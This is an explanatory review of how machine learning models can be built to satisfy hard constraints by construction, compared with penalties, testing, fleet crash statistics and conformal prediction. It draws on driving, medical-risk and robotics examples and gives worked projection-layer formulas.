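# Guaranteed constraint satisfaction in safety-critical machine learning: what it secures and what it leaves open

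## What does it mean for a learned model to meet a requirement by construction?

In guaranteed constraint satisfaction, engineers build a machine learning model so that it cannot break stated rules. They write each rule in mathematical form, such as a maximum dose for an insulin pump, and design the model so that no input or training result can make it output a higher dose. More commonly, engineers train a model on examples, test it on others, and accept it if violations are rare enough. Research on guarantees concentrates on safety-critical uses such as driving, aviation, robotics and medicine, where a single wrong output can injure or kill someone.

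A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The most common kind is the neural network, which *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines as a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes f(Ax + b), and passes the result to the next layer. The table A and the list b hold the parameters, and f is a simple fixed function. Training searches for parameter values that bring the outputs close to the right answers, on average, over a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, and people can seldom work it out by reading the parameters.

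Two small networks in Bollig's lecture notes show why a low average error is no evidence that a model obeys a particular rule. They have the same structure and differ only in their parameters. One computes the larger of two inputs exactly. The other returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Every answer is within 2 per cent of the correct one. Yet if the rule is that the output must never exceed the larger input, the network breaks it in two cases out of three. Average error treats slight overshoots and undershoots alike, but only overshoots break this rule. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) points out that a network can break a rule even when the function it imitates obeys the rule everywhere, especially where that function only just obeys it.

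A designer can repair the faulty network by adding a final step that caps the output at the larger input. No choice of parameters can then produce an overshoot. The output may still be far too low, such as 5 for the inputs 4 and 93.

### Soft constraints, hard constraints and statistical assurance

A requirement is a rule that people set, rather than one learned from data, about what a system must or must not do. For an input x, the feasible set C(x) contains every output that satisfies the constraints for that input. In the example above, C(x) contains every number up to the larger input.

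Developers most often handle a requirement as a soft constraint. They add a penalty to the quantity that training makes small:

average error + λ × average violation

Developers choose the penalty weight λ. Training then balances violations against errors, and the finished model can still violate the requirement. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), how well this works depends on the penalty weights, the quality of the optimisation and the coverage of the training data.

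A hard constraint is a requirement in mathematical form that the system's design makes impossible to violate, given stated assumptions. For a network f with parameters θ, the claim is:

f(x; θ) lies in C(x), for every input x and every θ

This is compliance by construction because the requirement holds for "every θ". The system's design ensures it, whatever values training gives the parameters. Min and Azizan note that some standard parts of neural networks already work this way. A sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a softmax function turns any list of numbers into non-negative ones that add up to 1. More complicated rules need a projection layer, a final network layer that moves a violating output into the feasible set. The assumptions behind the guarantee can be simple. For example, Min and Azizan must assume that at least one acceptable output exists for every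 input.

A team can also train a network in the ordinary way and then try to prove that it obeys a rule, which is called formal verification. The proof covers one set of parameter values, so the team has to prove the rule again after retraining. Min and Azizan add that the verification methods able to settle every case have not scaled to networks of practical size.

Statistical assurance uses samples as evidence that violations are rare, typically that their probability is below some small number ε, for inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case. If a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to intervene, the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles on the same kind of roads. The paper adds that this inference can stop holding if, for example,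 other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

### Kinds of requirement

Requirements differ in how much a designer has to look at in order to tell whether the system has met them.

| Kind | Example | In symbols | What a check must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on an output | A predicted probability lies between 0 and 1 | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 | One number |
| Relation between outputs | A traffic light is not both red and green | not (red and green) | The whole output for one input |
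| Relation between input and output | Two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision | f(x) = f(x′) if x and x′ differ only in gender | Inputs together with outputs, here for pairs of applicants |
| Condition over time | Whenever a reading reaches a critical level γ, it soon drops below γ again | if r(t) ≥ γ, then r(s) < γ for some s between t and t + T | A sequence of states of the machine and its surroundings |

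The loan rule and the condition over time come from Bollig's notes. A sigmoid keeps a probability between 0 and 1. Leaving gender out of the model's input is an even simpler way to meet the loan rule, although other facts about an applicant may reveal their gender. Conditions over time are harder to meet because no single output can satisfy them. Whether a temperature falls again depends on how the boiler responds to the controller, so the designer needs a mathematical description of both the boiler and the network.

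### Models that broke rules known in advance

*Machine Learning with Requirements: a Manifesto* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) bases its argument on two cases. In both cases, the models were of standard types, and practitioners could have written down the rules before collecting any data.

The driving case uses the dataset from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), published a year earlier. It contains 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Boxes mark the road users and traffic lights in every frame, and each box has labels, drawn from a list of 41, for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. *ROAD-R* adds 243 logical rules about which labels can go together. The 41 labels can be combined in about 2.2 trillion ways, and the rules permit just under five million of them, or roughly two in a million.

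They then trained six video models that were among the best of the time. Each model gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the label counts if its score passes a threshold that the user sets. The manifesto reports that at least 89% of predictions broke at least one rule at every threshold. The ROAD-R paper had reported a minimum above 90%, rising to 99% at a threshold of 0.9. All six models sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green.

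The models behind these percentages were not very accurate. Their mean average precision, a standard detection score with a maximum of 100, ranged from 27.6 to 30.8. Two of the rules also require labels rather than forbid them. Every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location, so a model that returns no labels breaks both. Most predictions broke about two rules, and at high thresholds many of these failures may have been missing labels rather than contradictory ones. Still, accuracy was a poor guide to compliance, since one of the more accurate models broke more rules than the least accurate one.

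ROAD-R also compared soft and hard constraints on the same six models. Penalties during training often raised accuracy but did not significantly reduce the number of rule-breaking predictions at any of the three weights tested. A correction step after the model, which replaces a forbidden combination of labels with a permitted one, removed every violation and took about a thousandth of a second. All six models lost a little accuracy when the step changed as few labels as possible, but accuracy held steady or rose slightly when it prioritized changing the labels that the model usually got wrong. The best system combined a penalty with a correction step and scored 31.8, against 30.8 for the same network without them. On this evidence, compliance did not have to reduce accuracy, though every correct label in the dataset already satisfied the rules.

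The researchers set that last condition to exclude rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which people do not always follow. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. A hard constraint that placed all pedestrians at crossings would have ruled out the correct description of that scene.

In the medical case, the models predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes. Anyone who develops the disease within five years has also developed it within ten, so the predicted risk should never fall as the time horizon lengthens. Giunchiglia and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people in Britain, and selected participants aged 40 or over with no history of diabetes. They trained models to predict the risk within one year, within two years, and so on up to ten, using 18 facts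 about each person. Nothing in this set-up forced the ten predictions to be consistent with one another. With logistic regression (a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid) and random forests (an average over many decision trees), predicted risk fell at least once for about 20% of patients. With neural networks and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees built in sequence, it fell at least once for over 99%.

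The preprint of *Machine learning with requirements* describes the direct real-world harm in this example as "likely limited", a remark the later journal version omits. The paper also reports that the random forests, which had the fewest violations, were the least accurate models at the five-year horizon. The violation count is also limited because it does not distinguish a patient whose predicted risk dipped once, very slightly, from one whose predicted risk halved.

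The diabetes rule is easy to satisfy by construction. A network can be designed to predict probabilities for eleven mutually exclusive outcomes, with diabetes first appearing in year one, year two and so on to year ten, or not appearing within ten years. A softmax makes each probability non-negative, and the n-year risk is the sum of the first n. Extending the period adds only non-negative terms, so the predicted risk cannot fall, though it may still be far too high or too low for a given patient.

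Similar inconsistencies turn up in more recent models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a language model further on forecasting questions, then checked whether its probabilities respected logical relations, such as the one between the chance of two events both happening and the chance of each alone. Violations fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, but consistency between a statement and its negation got worse in places.

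From their two cases, Giunchiglia and colleagues concluded that requirements should come first in development and shape every later stage. Rules can catch labelling mistakes during annotation, determine the model's structure, and supply part of its training signal, and testers can check them one by one. If a rule fails in testing, the developers either revise it or handle it outside the model. The authors expected requirements to change during development and treated accuracy as one requirement among several. In the journal version, they also ask for requirements to be written in a formal language where possible, so that software can build them into a model automatically.

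### The dispute over what rules can capture

Supporters of hard constraints want rules that hold for every input. Min and Azizan's main objection to penalties is that penalties guarantee nothing on inputs far from the training data, where a safety-critical system most needs a guarantee. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise offers "provable guarantees on constraint adherence for all inputs", for constraints that are linear in the model's outputs. Such a proof is attractive because it needs no assumption about which inputs will arrive. A team that has tested a car only on dry roads knows little about how it will behave in snow, but if the car's model ends in a sigmoid, the team knows that the model's output will still be between 0 and 1.

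Critics reply that the rules that matter most cannot be stated in terms of a model's inputs and outputs. Bollig, who teaches verification, concedes much of this, saying that it is extremely hard to state when a picture shows a dog and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) call writing such specifications for images and text "often impractical—if not impossible" in *The CAISAR Platform*. They observe that research has concentrated instead on local robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. A classifier can have this property and still be wrong, for example by consistently labelling a dog as a cat.

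Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that people care about what happens in the world, and that bounds on a model's output, such as token probabilities between 0 and 1, guarantee little about it. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour guarantees, accept that constraining outputs is different from constraining outcomes. A rule about outcomes needs a world model, a mathematical description of what the system's outputs cause, and they admit that a ban on "harmful" advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed one. They argue that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds answers that this only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate.

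Drawing on studies of industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety is a property of whole systems, including the people and organisations in them, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. This objection would hold even if every rule were easy to write. They would prefer to design the hazard out of the system altogether, and they object that AI developers apply safety by design only to the model.

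ROAD-R includes a rule that a traffic light cannot be both red and green. When a model assigns both labels to a light, the correction step must delete at least one, and deleting either satisfies the rule. If the light is red, deleting "red" could send the car through it. The critics are right that nobody can write "report red when the light is red" as a formula over pixels. The weaker rule is still useful because the engineers who write the car's planning software can rely on never receiving a light labelled both red and green.

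## How much can testing and statistical bounds show?

The main argument for building requirements into a model is that a rule such as "never both red and green" can then hold for every input, while tests cover only the inputs someone has tried. The worst failures in safety-critical work are very rare, and showing that a failure is very rare takes an enormous number of tests. Ruling out a failure by proof takes no more work if it would happen once in a billion hours than if it would happen every day. The best counterargument is that large fleets of machines now collect far more evidence than was once possible, and that this evidence concerns injuries and deaths rather than a model's outputs.

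### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that no failures in n independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the probability of failure. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. It cannot be much tighter, because a system that fails once in 400 uses has nearly an even chance of passing 300 trials.

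Engineers often want life-critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show this, or about 342,000 years for a single system. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), did the same calculation for cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

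The required mileage is lowest when no deaths occur. By the same method, a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to bound the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving alone before releasing them to the public.

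The number of test miles required depends on which human drivers the cars have to match. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* gives a higher death rate for 2022, 1.35 per 100 million miles, which would lower the requirement to about 222 million miles. It also cites safety researcher Philip Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that the cars match those drivers would take about 600 million miles.

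### Why Butler and Finelli thought testing could not work

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made the argument for aircraft software two decades earlier, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem.

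The first is to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers have already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug is rarer than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The second is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Testing cannot rule out shared errors in a particular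 system, because versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably run for 100 years without doing so.

Butler and Finelli did allow one exception, for systems that handle few inputs in service, provided testers can reproduce those inputs quickly. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system handled only one a day, and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 1.32 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also found that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, was closer to Butler and Finelli, describing the reliability levels that engineers can scientifically justify as "relatively modest".

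The argument gives structural enforcement only limited support. Butler and Finelli also wrote that no experiment could show whether redundancy or formal verification works better at such low failure rates, so engineers would have to choose by extrapolation or by reasoning. A hard constraint rules out only one kind of failure, so enforcing one does not prove that the whole system fails less than once in a billion hours.

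### What a large fleet can show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. However, Waymo drove those miles while running a public taxi service, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while it gathered the evidence.

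Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its own crash counts come from reports required by the US government. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage statistics for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It counts every crash in which its car is hit or hits something, regardless of fault.

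On this basis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, or about 183 where human drivers would have had 1,024. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, or about 3 instead of 58. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% lower, and those involving cyclists were 86% lower. In September, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported the latest update, which was the first to express the record as a number of crashes avoided.

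Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates, using a standard method for counts of rare events. Based on 183 injury crashes, the interval for the reduction in such crashes is about 79% to 85%, if the human rate is exactly right. The interval for the reduction in serious injuries is wider, about 85% to 99%, because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

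Waymo's researchers had published the method in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, 2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, provided a more independent check. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the official description of every crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, but they still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

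| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Allowance for crashes that people do not report | Raises the human injury rate | Leaves out minor Waymo crashes |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% (95% interval: 68% to 89%) |

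Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction in crashes of all kinds, with an interval from 60% to 75%. Results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, too few to support any conclusion, because that number is compatible with a rate well below the human one or more than three times as high.

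The two studies agree closely on injuries overall, but their human baselines differ widely. In San Francisco, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS study. Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's rate in the IIHS study is 0.31, about three-quarters below even the lower human figure. Waymo's cars therefore appear to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the difference depends on how the baseline is calculated.

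Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in their sample of 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the federal data were too poor to monitor a large expansion.

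An average can also hide important problems. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that overall failure rates miss negligent driving and the transfer of risk, as when total injuries fall but one group of road users suffers more injuries. Negligent driving can coexist with a good crash record. Northeastern University's *How safe are self-driving cars really?* (2025) reported in December that some robotaxis were breaking traffic laws and that Waymo was recalling 3,067 vehicles.

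Despite these limits, a fleet record measures what people care about. It counts injuries from any cause, including causes that no engineer thought to write a rule about. In 53 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS sample, the Waymo car did not strike the other vehicle or person, and in 28 it was standing still. A constraint that stopped the car from hitting the vehicle in front would have prevented few of these crashes. Constraints on a model's outputs don't measure harm, and a system could satisfy them all while injuring more people than human drivers do.

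But the record covers only the software, places and weather that produced it, and a new software release could behave differently. Waymo pools its releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison, so a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it has fewer. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week and could cover that distance fairly quickly, but showing the same for deaths would again take hundreds of millions of miles.

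A new city raises the same problem, because the injury rate for human drivers in Waymo's comparison is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo does not treat the record as proof that a release is safe enough, and judges each release by a separate process before deployment. A hard constraint on outputs still applies in a new city, in snow or after a software update, as long as the new software includes it.

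The fleet argument also works better for cars than for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even if there had been no failures in that time, the rule of three would show only that failures happen less than once in about 3.6 million hours. The aircraft target is more than 250 times stricter. Fleets can produce useful evidence about driving because the standard of comparison is human drivers, who crash fairly often.

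### Conformal prediction

A team with only a few hundred test cases can still use conformal prediction to obtain a more modest statistical guarantee. The method works with any trained model and does not assume that its errors follow a particular distribution.

1. The team sets aside n examples that played no part in training. These form the calibration set.
2. It runs the model on each example and records a score for how wrong the model was, here the size of the error in metres.
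3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and chooses the error rate α that it will accept. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th score.
4. For each new input, the system returns every answer whose score would be no more than q. If q is 4 metres and the model predicts 30, the system returns the range from 26 to 34.

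The coverage formula is:

P(the true answer is in the returned range) ≥ 1 − α

The proof depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Under this assumption, when the team ranks the new score with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than q. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable. If the team calibrates on dry roads and the car then drives in rain, the formula no longer applies, and most new errors may be larger than q.

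Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 5% of journeys take place in the rain, the range could be wrong on every one of them and still be right 90% of the time overall. The method also needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, since otherwise the position in step 3 would be past the end of the list. That is 19 examples for an error rate of 5% and about a billion for an error rate of one in a billion, so the same arithmetic that Butler and Finelli described applies to conformal prediction.

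### A robot that can decline to act

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method to decide when a robot arm should not move. The models in the study turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some such systems generate several candidate movements and carry out the highest-rated one, even if all of them are unsafe. BOKBO checks the chosen movement before the arm makes it, as a safety filter does, but relies on samples rather than a model of the robot's physics.

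In simulated tests, the robot handled groceries such as milk, ketchup and butter. Nearly all the violations came from pressing too hard. Singh and colleagues used expert demonstrations to set a separate force limit for each object, because a single limit of 50 newtons would have classed 92% of the butter demonstrations as unsafe. A small network then scored each chosen movement for its risk of a violation.

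Calibration sets the highest score at which the robot may still act. For a target ε and a calibration set of n decisions, the rule is:

(decisions that the robot would carry out and that are violations) / n ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1)

With a 5% target and 75 calibration decisions, for example, the robot may carry out at most two violations in the calibration set. Abstention reduced the share of executed movements that were violations from 8.6% to a median of 2.7%. The robot acted in 78% of cases and completed about as many tasks as it did without abstention.

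Most of this improvement came from predicting violations, rather than from the conformal method. In a separate comparison, the researchers chose a threshold on held-out data, without a guarantee, and got a violation rate of 3.4%, against 3.1% for BOKBO. Calibration made the results more consistent across runs, with BOKBO's range reaching 6.1% and the simpler method's reaching 14.3%.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than the paper's theorem suggests. According to the theorem, at most 5% of the movements the robot carries out will be violations, but the calibration rule applies that limit to all decisions, including those where the robot does nothing. If the robot acts 78% of the time, violations could make up as much as 6.4% of its movements. In the tests, at most 5% of movements were violations in 86% of the random splits of the data.

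Singh and colleagues then changed the conditions after calibration. They report that the bound held under four shifts, but their results cover only three, plus the original conditions. The shifts were a harder setting of the same tasks, objects not in the calibration set, and a different group of tasks. The median violation rate was between 3.8% and 4.4%, below the 5% target, but the bound held on only 78% to 81% of splits.

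The bound failed when the level of random noise rose above the range used in calibration. The system creates its candidates by adding noise to one movement, and calibration had covered noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20. The median violation rate was 5.4% at 0.21 and 8.7% at 0.25, which is about the same as for the robot without abstention under the original conditions. The robot also abstained less often, acting in 84% of cases instead of 78%.

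Noise is a setting in the robot's own software, so engineers could use a hard constraint to keep it within the calibrated range. They have less control over what people ask the robot to pick up. When the researchers trained the violation predictor on seven of the ten tasks and tested it on the other three, the median violation rate was 5.2% for tomato sauce, 5.7% for milk and 9.4% for ketchup. The researchers report that the bound held for the first two, although both medians are above 5%.

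## How is a neural network built so that it cannot break a constraint?

How hard it is to build a rule into a network depends on the shape of the feasible set. One line of code can enforce a limit on a single number, but enforcing a long list of interacting rules can take far longer than running the network.

### Limits that fit inside an ordinary layer

The sigmoid of a number z is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Since e⁻ᶻ is always positive, the result lies between 0 and 1. To keep a dose between 0 and 10 units, a designer multiplies the sigmoid by 10.

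A softmax makes outputs add up to 1 by replacing each raw output z with eᶻ and dividing by the total. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the final outputs are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The same calculation can split a fixed budget between several uses.

Some rules concern how an output responds to an input. For example, a braking system should never brake less because the car is going faster. If every number in each layer's table A is zero or positive, and each layer's function f never decreases, then raising an input cannot lower any number in later layers, including the output. To keep each number in A from going negative, a designer can let training adjust a number v and use v² as the entry in A.

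This restriction can also rule out good models. Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) for f. With ReLU and no negative weights, the output can only curve upwards as the input rises, so the braking force could never level off at high speed unless the designer chose a different f. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) note in *DeepSaDe* that such guarantees usually work only for particular combinations of model and constraint. A projection layer is more flexible because it can correct the output of any network.

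### Projecting onto one linear constraint

Suppose that a network produces a list of raw outputs u, and that the final outputs y must satisfy

a · y ≤ b

Here a is a list of weights, b is a limit, and a · y means multiplying a and y entry by entry and adding the results. Both a and b may depend on the input. With two outputs, the boundary of the feasible set is a straight line.

If u satisfies the constraint, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the layer moves it to the nearest permitted point. The shortest route to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, which is the direction of a, so the new point is u − ta for some number t. That point lies on the boundary when

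a · (u − ta) = b

t = (a · u − b) / (a · a)

ReLU combines the two cases, because it returns zero when u already satisfies the constraint:

P(u) = u − a × ReLU(a · u − b) / (a · a)

Min and Azizan give an example in which the first output must be at least x times the second, where x is the input. In the standard form, a = [−1; x] and b = 0. Suppose x = 1 and the raw output is [3; 5]. Then a · u = −3 + 5 = 2, so the output breaks the constraint by 2. Dividing this by a · a = 2 gives t = 1, and the layer returns [3; 5] − [−1; 1] = [4; 4].

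The formula works for any raw output, so even an untrained network would satisfy the constraint.

### Several constraints at once

With more than one constraint, there is generally no formula for the nearest permitted point, and the layer would have to solve an optimisation problem for every input. HardNet-Aff, Min and Azizan's layer for linear constraints, avoids this by accepting a permitted point that may not be the nearest. It handles constraints of the form

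bˡ ≤ Ay ≤ bᵘ

A is now a table with one row for each constrained quantity, and bˡ and bᵘ list the lower and upper limits. Setting the two limits equal gives an equality. The layer computes

P(u) = u + A⁺ [ReLU(bˡ − Au) − ReLU(Au − bᵘ)]

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. The square bracket contains the change that each quantity needs, which is zero for those already within their limits. A⁺ converts these changes into changes in the outputs. Multiplying the formula by A shows why it works. Since AA⁺ leaves any list unchanged, every quantity that was too high lands on its upper limit, every quantity that was too low lands on its lower limit, and the rest keep their values.

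For example, take the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3, and a raw output of [3; −1]. Here y₁ exceeds its limit by 2, but the sum is within its limit. HardNet-Aff lowers y₁ to 1 and keeps the sum at 2, which gives [1; 1]. The nearest permitted point is [1; −1], so the change to y₂ was unnecessary.

The proof assumes that for each input, at least one output satisfies all the constraints, and that A has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A therefore cannot have more rows than the output has entries.

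Suppose a designer gives a single output the limits y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2 as separate rows. The inverse in the formula for A⁺ then does not exist. The usual substitute averages the two corrections, so a raw output of 3, which exceeds the limits by 2 and 1, is lowered by 1.5. The result, 1.5, still breaks the stricter limit. The designer could drop the redundant row here, but a robot with two controls may have to satisfy a dozen limits, none of which is redundant everywhere.

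### What the approximation theorem promises

The HardNet-Aff layer enforces hard constraints without preventing a network from learning the right function. A layer that always returned the same safe answer would also satisfy the constraint, but it would be useless. A large enough ordinary network can come as close as required to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Min and Azizan prove that networks with the layer can do the same for any such function that obeys the constraints, provided A also varies continuously with the input.

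The proof compares the error before and after the correction. If the target function obeys the constraints, the final error is at most K times the raw error, where K is the largest value over all inputs of

1 + 2 × ‖A⁺‖ × ‖A‖

The two norms measure how much A⁺ and A can stretch a list of numbers. If the raw network's error is small enough, the corrected network's error is therefore small too. K is at least 3. It can be very large when two constraints are almost parallel, because a small change in the constrained quantities may then require a large change in the outputs.

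The theorem establishes only that suitable parameters exist, not how large the network must be or whether training will find those parameters from a limited set of examples.

### HardNet's optimisation experiment

Min and Azizan tested the method on an artificial optimisation problem with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. Each input changed the values that the equalities required. The network had to minimise a given quantity, the objective, while satisfying all the constraints. They compared the method with others, including IPOPT, a conventional optimiser that solves each case from scratch, and DC3, a method for repairing outputs that Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021.

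| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Largest equality violation | Run time (milliseconds) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0.0 | 1,182 | None |
| Network without constraints | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.32 | 78 |
| Soft penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 78 |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 9.61 | 3,607 |
| HardNet-Aff | −14.10 | 0.0 | 6.69 | 1,344 |

The unconstrained network has the best objective only because it violates the constraints. The soft penalty eliminated inequality violations, at the reported precision, but left small violations in all 50 equality constraints. HardNet-Aff came within about 1.3% of IPOPT's objective and ran about 177 times faster. DC3's objective was 12% worse than IPOPT's, and DC3 took nearly three times as long to train as HardNet-Aff.

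The layer made HardNet-Aff take about 18 times as long to run as the network with a soft penalty, and about 17 times as long to train. The table reports violations to only one decimal place, so "0.0" could be a violation of up to 0.05. The evidence that HardNet-Aff satisfies the constraints exactly therefore comes from the proof rather than the table.

### More constraints than outputs

CAffNet, from Zhao and colleagues, removes the full-rank assumption. It relies on a geometric fact about feasible sets with flat sides: the corners, or the edges or faces if there are no corners, can be found by treating a small group of constraints as equalities. The group never needs more constraints than there are outputs. If the raw output breaks a rule, the layer takes these steps:

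1. It lists every group of constraints up to that size.
2. For each group, it moves the raw output to a point where those constraints hold as equalities. If there are many such points, a second trained network helps choose one.
3. It discards every candidate that breaks any of the original constraints.
4. It returns the remaining candidate closest to the raw output.

Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate remains whenever the feasible set is not empty. The result satisfies the constraints exactly, however badly the second network performs.

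The number of groups grows quickly, from 1,023 with five outputs and 11 constraints to 616,665 with 10 outputs and 20 constraints. On an optimisation problem with five variables, CAffNet took 1,298 milliseconds to process 1,000 test cases, and a version that checks fewer groups took 714. IPOPT took about 25,700 milliseconds. HardNet took 1.76 milliseconds but broke nearly all the equalities, because the problem had more constraints than its proof allows.

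### Curved and divided feasible sets

Many requirements are not linear. For example, the distance between a robot and an obstacle depends on the squares of the robot's coordinates. Layers for such requirements usually improve the output step by step, and most approach the feasible set without necessarily reaching it.

DC3 calculates some of the outputs from the others so that the equality constraints hold. It then takes a fixed number of small steps, each of which reduces how much the outputs violate the inequality constraints. According to Min and Azizan, its results are sensitive to the number and size of these steps, and it guarantees convergence only for linear constraints.

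Min and Azizan, with two colleagues, extended their own method to curved constraints in *HardNet++* (2026). At each step, the layer replaces the curved boundary with a straight approximation and projects onto that:

new y = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

The list r contains the current violations, and J contains the slopes of the constraints at the current point. The small number ε shortens the steps, and I is the identity matrix. For example, if a single output y must satisfy y² ≤ 4 and starts at 3, the first three steps without ε give 2.167, 2.006 and 2.00001. The output quickly approaches the limit of 2 but, in exact arithmetic, never reaches it.

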